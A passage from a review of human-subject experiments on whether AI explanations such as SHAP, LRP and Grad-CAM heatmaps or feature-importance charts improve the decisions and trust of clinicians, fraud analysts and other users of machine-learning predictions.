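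Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to the method. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants used a machine's predictions to help them judge whether texts were deceptive. Highlighting random words significantly increased their trust in those predictions. The study used text and a simpler model, but its result is a good reason to include meaningless heatmaps when comparing SHAP, LRP and Grad-CAM. Without them, researchers cannot tell whether people are responding to what the method computed or just to the presence of colours.

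Newer comparisons do not always measure trust. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people compared Grad-CAM with three SHAP-type heatmaps and chose the one or two that they thought gave "the clearest and most accurate explanation". In Achtibat and colleagues' study, clarity was a poor predictor of how well people could use an explanation, so the heatmaps chosen in *MorphoSHAP* may not be the most useful ones.

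### SHAP charts and a simpler alternative

SHAP charts do not seem to cause the doubt that SHAP heatmaps did. Clinicians who ordered blood for operations reported more trust with a SHAP chart than with the result alone. But *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024), which tested 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, found that SHAP charts can still inspire less trust than other explanations.

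Participants read about invented patients and saw the risk of stomach or gullet cancer that a program called QCancer had calculated for each one. They also saw an explanation from SHAP or Occlusion-1, a simpler attribution method. Occlusion-1 changes one feature at a time to the value of a healthy baseline patient and records how much the prediction changes. For a woman with a predicted risk of 31.9%, it attributed 30.8 percentage points to difficulty swallowing, so her predicted risk without that symptom would be about 1%.

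This is easier to put into words than a SHAP score, which averages over many combinations of features. But Occlusion-1 scores don't add up to the prediction. The six in this example total 108 points, more than three times the woman's risk, because several features raise the risk mainly in combination and each one's score includes the same increase.

All participants were shown SHAP explanations as charts. Half were shown Occlusion-1 explanations as charts and half as text. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it.

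| Difference from the SHAP chart, in points out of 10 | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in Occlusion-1 chart | +0.39 | +0.57* |
| Trust in Occlusion-1 text | +0.46* | +0.23 |
| Reported understanding of Occlusion-1 chart | +0.04 | +0.51 |
| Reported understanding of Occlusion-1 text | +0.80* | +0.67* |

*Statistically significant.

Rago and colleagues concluded that format often matters more than content. Their results support this best for the public's reported understanding. The Occlusion-1 chart did no better than the SHAP chart, but the Occlusion-1 scores written as text did clearly better than both charts. The evidence is weaker for trust. The public trusted the text significantly more than the SHAP chart, but the medical students favoured the Occlusion-1 chart, and neither group's trust differed significantly between the Occlusion-1 text and chart.

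No participant saw a SHAP explanation as text, because the researchers could not find accurate wording that was easy to follow. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would trust SHAP more in words. The researchers also asked about trust in the explanation rather than in QCancer, and a patient could reasonably dislike a chart and still believe the risk estimate.

Participants also understood less than they thought. When both groups chose among four descriptions of what a SHAP percentage meant, they did about as well as if they had guessed, although they had rated their understanding of the SHAP charts at an average of 5.6 (public) and 6.2 (students) out of 10. The medical students did better than chance on Occlusion-1, but neither group recognised its meaning significantly better than SHAP's. The researchers suggest that the task may have been too hard. This is possible, but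 the correct answer was a single sentence about the chart participants had just used.

### LRP has hardly been tested on domain experts

Most of what researchers know about how people respond to LRP comes from students and online participants looking at everyday photographs. The best evidence that LRP heatmaps add anything comes from *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), because it included people who saw no heatmaps. Its 64 online participants predicted whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar pictures and the network's results on them. Half also saw LRP heatmaps for these 12 examples.

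Participants who saw heatmaps correctly predicted what the network would do with a new picture 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't, which was only just significant (p = 0.045). The difference amounts to less than one extra correct answer per person, even though participants earned a bonus for each correct answer. The heatmaps drew their attention to particular features that the network used, such as parts of an animal, but knowing these features helped them little in making these predictions.

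Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, tested LRP and two other methods by uncovering photographs bit by bit, starting with the parts that a method had scored as most important, and recording how soon online participants recognised the object. LRP did about as well as the other two, although the methods often highlighted different regions. The study did not measure trust, and participants could, without understanding the classifier, recognise a shark from a few patches that showed parts of it.

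Labarta and colleagues chose photographs of everyday objects because they assumed most people are experts on them, but some participants said they had never seen some of the fruits and animals. Labarta's team expected that specialists might respond differently, since specialists know which details matter in their field. LRP's inventors hoped that experts could use its heatmaps to check a classifier's decisions. To test this, researchers would need pathologists or radiologists, some wrong predictions, and a comparison group that works without heatmaps.

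## Do heatmaps help experts read images more accurately?

An AI's predictions usually help experts read medical images more accurately, but adding a heatmap usually makes little further difference. Experiments with hospital clinicians, dermatologists and sonographers, published between 2023 and 2025, all support this. The main exception is a 2024 paper in which factory inspectors and radiologists did clearly better with a heatmap than with the AI's score alone.

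To find out what a heatmap adds, researchers have to compare how well experts do with the same AI's predictions when the heatmap is shown and when it isn't. If they compare against experts working alone, almost any heatmap would look useful as long as it came with a good prediction. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review, counted 87 studies that compared people working with and without AI, and 76 of them reported positive results. The same review found that explanations had both positive and negative effects.

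### Chest X-rays and biased models

The largest experiment, which Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice that a model is biased. American regulators had hoped they would, according to the University of Michigan's account of the research, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the experiment, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and test results, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition).

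Each clinician first judged two patients without AI. In six further cases they saw a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly chose about half of the clinicians to see heatmaps with all these predictions. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Adding the published changes to this figure gives their accuracy with each model:

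| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. In an example that the University of Michigan published, the heatmap highlighted the bones of a patient who did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it. Most of the harm that the biased models did to the clinicians' diagnoses remained when heatmaps highlighted irrelevant areas like these. By contrast, most students in the wolves and huskies experiment worked out what a bad classifier was doing from explanations that highlighted snow, which was equally irrelevant.

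The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding heatmaps raised it by about 2.3 points. This gain was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit is possible. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than with no AI, so the heatmaps were not an adequate safeguard.

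The result for the standard model is more encouraging but less certain. Clinicians improved by 2.9 points with predictions alone and by 4.4 points with predictions and heatmaps. The margins of error overlap a lot (0.5 to 5.2 and 2.0 to 6.9), so the extra 1.5 points may be due to chance.

Random assignment is a major strength, because practice and tiredness should have affected both groups equally. The main weakness is that clinicians judged written cases online, and each saw only three biased predictions. Someone who used the same model for months would have more chances to notice that it kept predicting pneumonia in old people.

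### Diagnosing melanoma

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, gave clinicians much better explanations than heatmaps that highlight a patient's bones. They asked 14 dermatologists to mark the features that identified melanomas and harmless moles in 3,611 photographs, and trained a network to recognise these features. The network classified a lesion as a melanoma if it found at least two melanoma features, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge.

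Clinicians saw the name of each feature the network had found, with an outline derived from Grad-CAM around its location. Dermatologists who advised the researchers had rejected the usual coloured heatmap because it hid the lesion, so they had to switch between two pictures. The researchers had also trained the network to make its Grad-CAM maps match areas that dermatologists had marked, so the explanations were plausible by design. The study tested text and Grad-CAM regions together, rather than Grad-CAM alone.

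In 2022, a group of 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists, diagnosed the same lesions in three rounds at least two weeks apart. They worked without AI in the first round, saw the AI's diagnosis in the second, and saw both its diagnosis and its explanation in the third. Accuracy in the table is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that were identified correctly.

| | Alone | With AI diagnosis | With AI diagnosis and explanation |
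|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Trust in the AI's diagnosis (1 to 10, calculated) | – | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 10, calculated) | – | 7.5 | 7.8 |

The AI's diagnosis alone raised accuracy by six points. Adding the explanation raised it by less than one more point, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). With the explanation, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same. Agreement with the AI rose significantly, by 2.4 points. Agreement with wrong diagnoses rose more, by 4.8 points, but this increase was not statistically significant. Each clinician saw only about three wrong diagnoses, so the study could not measure over-reliance precisely, but it found no sign that the explanations reduced over-reliance.

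Chanda and colleagues report that explanations increased trust by 17.5%, but their published averages for confident and uncertain predictions imply that trust rose only from about 6.7 to 7.0 out of 10, or by roughly 3.5%. The larger number probably comes from averaging the percentage changes for individual lesions, which exaggerates increases because a rise from 2 to 4 counts as +100% but a fall from 4 to 2 counts as only −50%. The reported 12% rise in confidence is also smaller when calculated from the averages. Both increases were statistically significant but small.

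Trust also depended much more on agreement than on explanations. Clinicians' trust ratings averaged 7.55 when they agreed with the AI's diagnosis and 4.80 when they did not. They trusted a melanoma diagnosis more when the AI's listed features overlapped with those they had chosen in the first round, but the correlation was weak (0.23). For moles, the correlation was slightly negative. Many participants disagreed with a reason the AI often gave for calling something a mole.

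More worryingly, clinicians trusted the AI no less when it was uncertain. Each explanation was labelled "strong evidence" or "some evidence" so that they could tell when to be careful, but they rated their trust at 6.95 when the AI was confident and 6.96 when it was not. If the explanations had helped them trust the AI appropriately, the second rating should have been lower.

Experience may have made the explanations more useful. Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a special magnifier, tended to gain slightly more from them, while a group who rarely used dermoscopy became less accurate. The correlation was only 0.2, so experience is a weak predictor of how much any individual would gain. The pattern is consistent with the idea that people need to know what a feature means before they can check whether the AI has found it.

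### Estimating the age of a fetus

In the 2025 ultrasound experiment, Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from images of the head. Clinicians normally do this by measuring the head and consulting a growth chart, so none of the participants had trained to do it by eye. They judged 65 images in each of three rounds, at least a day apart. Like the dermatologists, they worked alone in the first round, saw the AI's estimate in the second, and saw both the estimate and its explanation in the third. The explanation used heatmaps to compare the image with training images.

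| | Alone | With AI estimate | With AI estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the AI's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

Again, most of the improvement came from the prediction. None of the changes between the second and third rounds was significant. The researchers compared the average errors as if different people had taken part in each round, which makes real changes harder to detect. But a paired test on the ten individual changes they published is also not significant (p ≈ 0.35). The AI's average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better on average by copying its prediction every time.

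Explanations affected participants very differently. Six became more accurate and four less accurate, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. One of the two who improved most wrote that seeing which parts of the image the model used had "improved my level of trust and understanding". This person's estimates fell within the AI's range 49% of the time before the explanations and 98% afterwards. Another participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its predictions. That participant's agreement with the AI fell from 97% to 69%, and their average error rose by 4.4 days.

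The participants were mistaken to lose interest in the AI when its explanations were unconvincing, because it was much more accurate than they were. Their reaction was natural, and it would have been right if the AI had been bad. A confusing explanation can do harm by discouraging people from using a good prediction.

Participants who found the explanations more helpful tended to improve more (the correlation between their ratings and the change in their error was −0.74). None of the factors the researchers asked about beforehand, including age, experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit, but with ten participants, only a very strong predictor would have stood out. Participants' reported trust did not rise, and they became significantly less comfortable with the idea of using such algorithms in their own practice (average agreement fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5).

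### What a fixed order can hide

The dermatologists and the sonographers saw the explanations last, as did the health professionals who tested CORONET. This order made sense for measuring what each kind of help adds, but it mixes the effect of the explanations with the effect of repeating the task. If practice made people one point more accurate in each round and explanations made them one point less accurate, the two effects would cancel out and the study would show no change.

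Memory could instead have hidden a benefit of the explanations. A dermatologist who had already spent up to half an hour marking features on 15 photographs might recognise some of them later and repeat the same diagnosis, whatever the explanation. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that some of their participants may have become more confident only because they were doing the task for the third time. The small rise in the dermatologists' confidence could have the same cause.

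Both teams could have tested this by giving half of the participants the AI's predictions without explanations again in the third round. Practice and memory would then have affected both halves equally. They could also have varied the order, as the researchers did in the blood-ordering experiment with SHAP charts.

These results are still informative despite the fixed order. Practice usually helps, so it should have favoured the explanations, yet accuracy hardly rose. An experiment that Ud Din and colleagues describe in their 2026 review used the same order and had almost the same result. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad, another attribution method. The gain from adding heatmaps was not significant. The review rated this as one of only eight studies,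 out of about 50, with a low risk of bias.

A breast cancer experiment used an even longer fixed sequence. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 American clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They judged ten images without the AI, then ten more at each of four stages. The first stage showed the AI's suggestion, the second added probabilities, the third highlighted the suspected tumour, and the fourth marked areas of high and low confidence.

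High confidence scores increased trust but led to over-reliance and lower accuracy. When scores were low, clinicians trusted and agreed with the AI less and took longer. Some of the added features also increased stress. These results are a warning about confidence scores, which had worked best in Labarta and colleagues' test with everyday photographs. But the study provides little evidence about attribution heatmaps, because the highlighted tumours came from a separate network that outlines suspicious tissue before the classifier analyses the image. The outlines showed where a tumour might be, not what had influenced the classification.

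The way Rezaeian and colleagues collected answers may also have encouraged agreement. Once the AI started making suggestions, participants rated their agreement with each one on a five-point scale and had to give their own diagnosis only if the rating was below 3. An undecided clinician could therefore give a 3 without having to make a diagnosis.

### Circuit boards and lung lesions

The best evidence for heatmaps comes from two experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In the first, in 2021, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland checked photographs of 200 circuit boards for faults such as missing components. In the second, in 2024, 113 American radiologists looked for lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either the AI's score alone or the score with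 a heatmap, so the results cannot be due to participants seeing the two versions in a fixed order.

The AI's score ran from 0 to 100, and a score below 90 indicated a possible fault or lesion. Accuracy is again the average of two percentages: the share of images with a fault or lesion that people judged correctly, and the share of images without one that they judged correctly.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
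|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Faults or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Both gains in accuracy were significant, at 7.7 percentage points for the workers (margin of error from 3.3 to 12.0) and 4.7 for the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). Heatmaps did not slow either group down. With or without heatmaps, the workers took about five seconds per board and the radiologists took 10 to 11 seconds per X-ray.

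In the factory study, workers with heatmaps accepted more right outputs and rejected more wrong ones than workers without them, and 73% of those with heatmaps did better than the AI alone. The finding about wrong outputs rests on very few images, because the AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards. On that count, workers with heatmaps accepted four of 130 wrong outputs in total, and those without accepted 15 of 110. The difference is significant, but it depends on five particular mistakes, and a different five might have been harder to spot.

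Overruling the AI's mistakes also accounted for little of the improvement. On average, workers with heatmaps judged about ten more boards correctly than workers without them, and the AI had been right about nearly all of these boards. The heatmaps helped mainly by keeping workers from rejecting the AI's correct judgments.

The radiologists' improvement with heatmaps came entirely from fewer false alarms. Judging by the published averages, they wrongly reported a lesion in about 14 of the 43 clear X-rays without heatmaps and in about 10 with them. This reduction is useful because each false alarm could send a healthy patient for a CT scan. But the radiologists found no more lesions with heatmaps than without, and Senoner and colleagues consider a missed lesion more serious than a false alarm.

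Radiologists with heatmaps also overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes, 50.8% compared with 57.7% without heatmaps. The AI was wrong about only five X-rays, so the difference may well be chance. Still, it contradicts the paper's general explanation that experts did better because they were more likely both to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. The experts in the factory did both, but the radiologists followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. They became more accurate because it was right about 45 of the 50 X-rays.

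### Why heatmaps did better in the factory

The workers could easily check a highlighted spot on a circuit board because they had a picture of a faultless board to compare it with. Their heatmaps marked places where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. If the colours covered an empty socket, the workers could see at once from the two pictures that a component was missing. They could dismiss the warning if both pictures looked the same at the marked spot. They didn't have to search for the possible fault themselves or know how the AI worked.

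Heatmaps helped online workers with no experience of the job almost as much. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with them, heatmaps raised accuracy by 6.3 points and the share of faults found by 11.3 points. The researchers had expected experts to gain more because they could compare the heatmap with their own knowledge. The similar results suggest that people needed only good eyesight and a reference picture to benefit from the heatmaps.

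The medical tasks offered fewer such checks. Dermatologists often judge the pattern of a whole lesion, and an outline around part of it does not show whether that part is dangerous. No single spot in an ultrasound image gives the age of a fetus, and one sonographer complained that the naked eye cannot analyse some of the areas the AI highlighted. The hospital clinicians in the biased-model experiment also had to consider symptoms and blood tests, but the heatmaps covered only the X-rays. Some checking is possible with lung lesions, because a radiologist can look at the highlighted spot and decide that it is only a harmless shadow. This may be why false alarms fell.

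The results also depend on what the comparison group was told. The Siemens workers and the radiologists did not know how accurate the AI was, and those without heatmaps saw only a number. A score of 85 out of 100 meant that the AI suspected a problem, although it looks reassuring. The dermatologists saw a clear diagnosis and knew how often the AI recognised melanomas and moles correctly, so they had less to gain from an explanation. Telling the radiologists that the AI was right about nine in ten X-rays might have persuaded them to follow it more often without any heatmap, but the experiment did not test this.

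Senoner and colleagues suggest another reason for their larger effect. In an earlier experiment they mention, apparently the one with biased models, explanations added only 1.5 points. They argue that seeing biased predictions may have reduced participants' trust. That could be true of that experiment, but it cannot be why explanations added so little for the dermatologists, sonographers and neurosurgeons, because nobody had deliberately biased their AI systems.

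Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of task and one kind of explanation. They also note that 14% of the images contained a fault or lesion, more than these experts would normally see, but they expect this mattered little because both groups saw the same images. The type of heatmap is a bigger limitation for conclusions about SHAP, LRP or Grad-CAM. The factory heatmaps showed differences from a normal product, not attribution scores, so a company that replaced them with Grad-CAM could not count on the same improvement.

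### Marks drawn by radiologists

People, not an AI, marked the images in two further experiments that are sometimes taken as evidence about heatmaps. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 223 physicians written advice about chest X-rays. Half of the X-rays also had arrows pointing to the relevant area, but the arrows had little or no effect on trust. A radiologist had written the advice and placed the arrows, though some participants thought both came from an AI.

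Arrows improved the accuracy of emergency and internal medicine physicians by 5.7 percentage points, which was just significant (p = 0.042). Radiologists improved by 3.4 points, which was not significant. They may benefit less because they already know where to look when they read a suggested diagnosis. They were also so accurate without arrows that they had little room to improve, and on the hardest X-ray, arrows seemed to help them considerably too. Help for non-specialists could be valuable, since they often have to read X-rays at night or in rural hospitals, when no radiologist is available.

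All the advice in the experiment was correct, and Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as accurate whenever the physician agreed with the advice. The results would therefore have looked the same if the arrows had only made physicians more willing to accept whatever they were told. The researchers chose this ideal case deliberately and called for tests with wrong advice. In an earlier study with the same X-rays, physicians had often failed to reject wrong advice.

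A 2024 experiment with 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, tested both correct and incorrect advice. Some participants saw boxes around the suspicious areas of a chest X-ray, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. Radiologists had prepared both types of explanation to imitate an AI. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw example X-rays. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with example X-rays, which was not a statistically significant difference.

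Physicians shown boxes also followed the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. Every participant saw an explanation with the advice, so the experiment cannot show whether boxes are better than no explanation. But when the advice was wrong, physicians shown boxes still got about three quarters of the diagnoses wrong, even though radiologists had drawn the boxes to imitate a high-performing AI.

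## Do feature-importance charts help people decide about individual cases?

SHAP charts made clinicians follow an AI's advice more closely in the blood-ordering experiment, but the results do not show whether they ordered the right amount. Experiments that checked decisions against a correct answer have found little or no benefit from adding feature-importance charts to the AI's output. The most direct tests of SHAP come from fraud detection, where the company eventually learns which purchases were fraudulent.

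### Fraud analysts with SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three professional fraud analysts to approve or reject 1,300 real purchases from an online retailer. The retailer's model scores every purchase for risk. Its system automatically approves low-scoring purchases and rejects high-scoring ones, so analysts mainly see the uncertain cases in between.

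The analysts judged 200 purchases from the purchase details alone and 200 with the model's score as well. They then judged 300 with a SHAP explanation of the score, 300 with a LIME explanation and 300 with one from TreeInterpreter (an attribution method for models built from decision trees). All three kinds of explanation looked alike, listing the six features with the largest contributions, in red if they pointed towards fraud and green if they pointed away from it.

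| | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Genuine purchases rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

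The researchers had selected the purchases so that half were fraudulent, so the analysts did about as well with the score as they would have by guessing at random. Jesus and colleagues suggest that the score misled them because the model's prediction was uncertain for every purchase. The score did save 15 seconds per purchase.

Accuracy was almost nine points higher with SHAP than with the score alone, but this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had chosen a sample size to detect differences of 15 points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of nine. Even if the gain was real, it only made up for most of the accuracy that the analysts lost when they were given the score, and they were still most accurate with no AI at all.

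### The same analysts under more realistic conditions

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and retailer, but made it more like the analysts' real work. Only 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, as in the retailer's own data, and the analysts could escalate a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague. In each condition, they judged 500 purchases they had not seen before.

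The researchers also measured mistakes in money, using what they call percent dollar regret:

$$\text{percent dollar regret}=\frac{\text{revenue lost through wrong decisions}}{\text{revenue if every decision were right}}$$

They estimated that approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs the retailer $300, because it loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. Rejecting a genuine $100 purchase costs an estimated $80, from a 50% chance of losing the sale ($50) and a 10% chance of losing $300 of future business ($30). Accuracy counts both mistakes equally.

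Two new conditions tested whether an explanation's content mattered. The six features were random in one and irrelevant in the other (for example, the seconds in the time of purchase).

| | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79 s |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51 s |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67 s |
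| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 58 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 66 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56 s |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62 s |

This time the score made the analysts significantly faster and more accurate, though it did not significantly reduce the revenue lost. None of the three real explanations improved on the score by any measure of correctness, and SHAP made the analysts significantly slower, by 16 seconds per purchase. About 6 of those seconds came from slightly more frequent escalation, because the times include ten minutes for each escalated purchase. The analysts probably spent most of the rest reading the chart and checking it against the purchase details.

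The choice of measure matters when judging LIME. The analysts were most accurate with it but also lost the most revenue, although the differences from the score alone were not significant. Someone who approved every purchase would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition, but would catch no fraud.

The analysts rated the available information as much worse when the features were random or irrelevant, but their decisions were about as good as with SHAP. They reported being sure of their decision in 24% of cases with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. Only the increases for TreeInterpreter and LIME were significant. LIME would therefore have come out best in an interview or questionnaire, although the retailer lost the most money with it.

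Neither experiment found a significant gain from SHAP over the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the earlier gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not. Amarasinghe and colleagues also call their conclusion drastically different from the earlier one, which is true for the score, because it lowered accuracy in 2021 and raised it in 2022.

The different share of fraud cannot fully explain why the score's effect reversed. If only 15% of the purchases in 2021 had been fraudulent, and the analysts had still caught fraud and rejected genuine purchases at the same rates, they would have been right about 77% of the time with the details alone, 72% with the score and 79% with SHAP. The score would still have appeared to reduce accuracy. The analysts may have behaved differently when fraud was rarer or when they could escalate a purchase. They also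 had more experience with such scores by 2022, and the 2021 result for the score is based on only 200 purchases.

Both experiments had only three participants, though these were all the analysts the company had for this work. They also went through the conditions in a fixed order. In 2022, SHAP came first among the explanations and the random features came last, by which time the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations. This could be why SHAP slowed them down more than random features did.

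A follow-up, *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), suggests why a short list of features may not suit this job. It compared the features that each method selected with those that analysts considered important. SHAP's match score was 2.15 for signs of fraud but only 1.22 for signs of a genuine purchase. When analysts see no fraud, they consider all the features about equally important. A chart of six features can point to something suspicious, but an analyst has to be satisfied that nothing else is wrong before approving a purchase.

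### Choosing an antidepressant

Doctors may have more to gain from an explanation when the AI is much better at the task than they are. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) created this situation for 220 American clinicians, nearly nine in ten of them psychiatrists, in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. Each clinician chose a drug for each of 17 written cases of depression, five without advice and 12 with it.

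Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair choice (0.5) or a worst choice (0). The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes. It recommended a best choice in two thirds of cases and a worst choice in the rest, so clinicians who always followed it would have scored 0.667. The clinicians scored 0.357 on their own and 0.356 with its advice.

Some recommendations came without an explanation. Others came with a list of four features from the patient's history, or with prescribing rules written by experts, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. Some came with a placebo explanation, a sentence stating only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes.

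| Clinicians' average score | Good advice | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Listing features made almost no difference when the advice was good. When the advice was bad, clinicians who saw the features averaged 0.262, the lowest average in the table and the only one significantly below their unaided score of 0.357. This is a reason for concern, but it does not prove that the features made bad advice more harmful, because the average without any explanation was 0.298 and the difference between the two was not significant.

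The experiment shows how clinicians respond to a short, readable list of reasons, which is also what a SHAP chart gives them. It did not test SHAP itself, because there was no real model for SHAP to explain.

The clinicians' ratings of the advice did not reliably indicate whether they used it. Clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning tended to rate the recommendations as more helpful, but those who described themselves as extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not at all familiar with it.

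### Treating sepsis in intensive care

Intensive care doctors' ratings of an explanation also did not predict what they prescribed. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) showed 86 doctors the records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctors chose hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. In some cases they saw only the record. In others they also saw the doses that other doctors had given similar patients, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's suggestion with a ranking of five features.

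Doctors who saw the AI's suggestion changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres per hour, compared with what doctors prescribed for the same patients from the record alone. With the feature ranking added, the change was 85 millilitres per hour. The vasopressor dose changed by the same amount with and without the ranking. Doctors took about 80 seconds per patient in every condition.

Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at only about 2 out of 5. Those who gave higher ratings did not follow the advice that came with explanations more closely than those who gave lower ones. Some doctors said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible.

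The AI in this experiment sorts patients into 750 groups and suggests doses for each group. The ranking listed the features on which the patient was most typical of their group, so the experiment did not test SHAP. The ranking could help explain why the AI had put a patient in a certain group, but not why patients in that group should get a certain dose. A better explanation might have had more influence, but the experiment could not show whether that would have improved decisions, because nobody knows the best doses for these patients.

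The same team then studied how doctors respond to dangerous advice from an AI. For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) built a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse. Nineteen doctors wore glasses that recorded where they looked. They chose doses, saw an AI's recommendation on a screen, and could then revise their choices. Some recommendations were safe, and others were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The screen also showed four explanations at once: the five most important features, a comparison with other possible doses, the predicted effect on the patient's risk of death, and similar cases from the training data.

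Doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation. Each explanation got an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that was not significant. Nagendran and colleagues found no sign that the explanations had protected doctors from bad advice, but they acknowledged that the sample was too small to rule out a real increase in attention to the explanations. Doctors' ratings of the explanations again did not match their behaviour, since the ratings did not correspond to how much they looked at them.

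The doctors still handled unsafe advice well. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, reported the decisions of all 38 doctors who took part, including those whose eye movements the glasses could not record. If the AI had been about to give the doses automatically, the doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% including cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones.

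Every recommendation came with explanations, so these figures cannot show whether the explanations contributed. The doses were extreme enough that an intensive care doctor could probably reject them using medical knowledge alone. Explanations would be more useful for subtler mistakes, which the experiment did not include.

### Beating the human and beating the AI

Whether a system looks successful depends on what researchers compare it with. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of a 2018 study in which five anaesthetists predicted low blood oxygen during surgery. They did better with an AI system that included SHAP explanations than on their own. Nobody tested them with the AI's predictions alone, so the improvement may have had nothing to do with SHAP.

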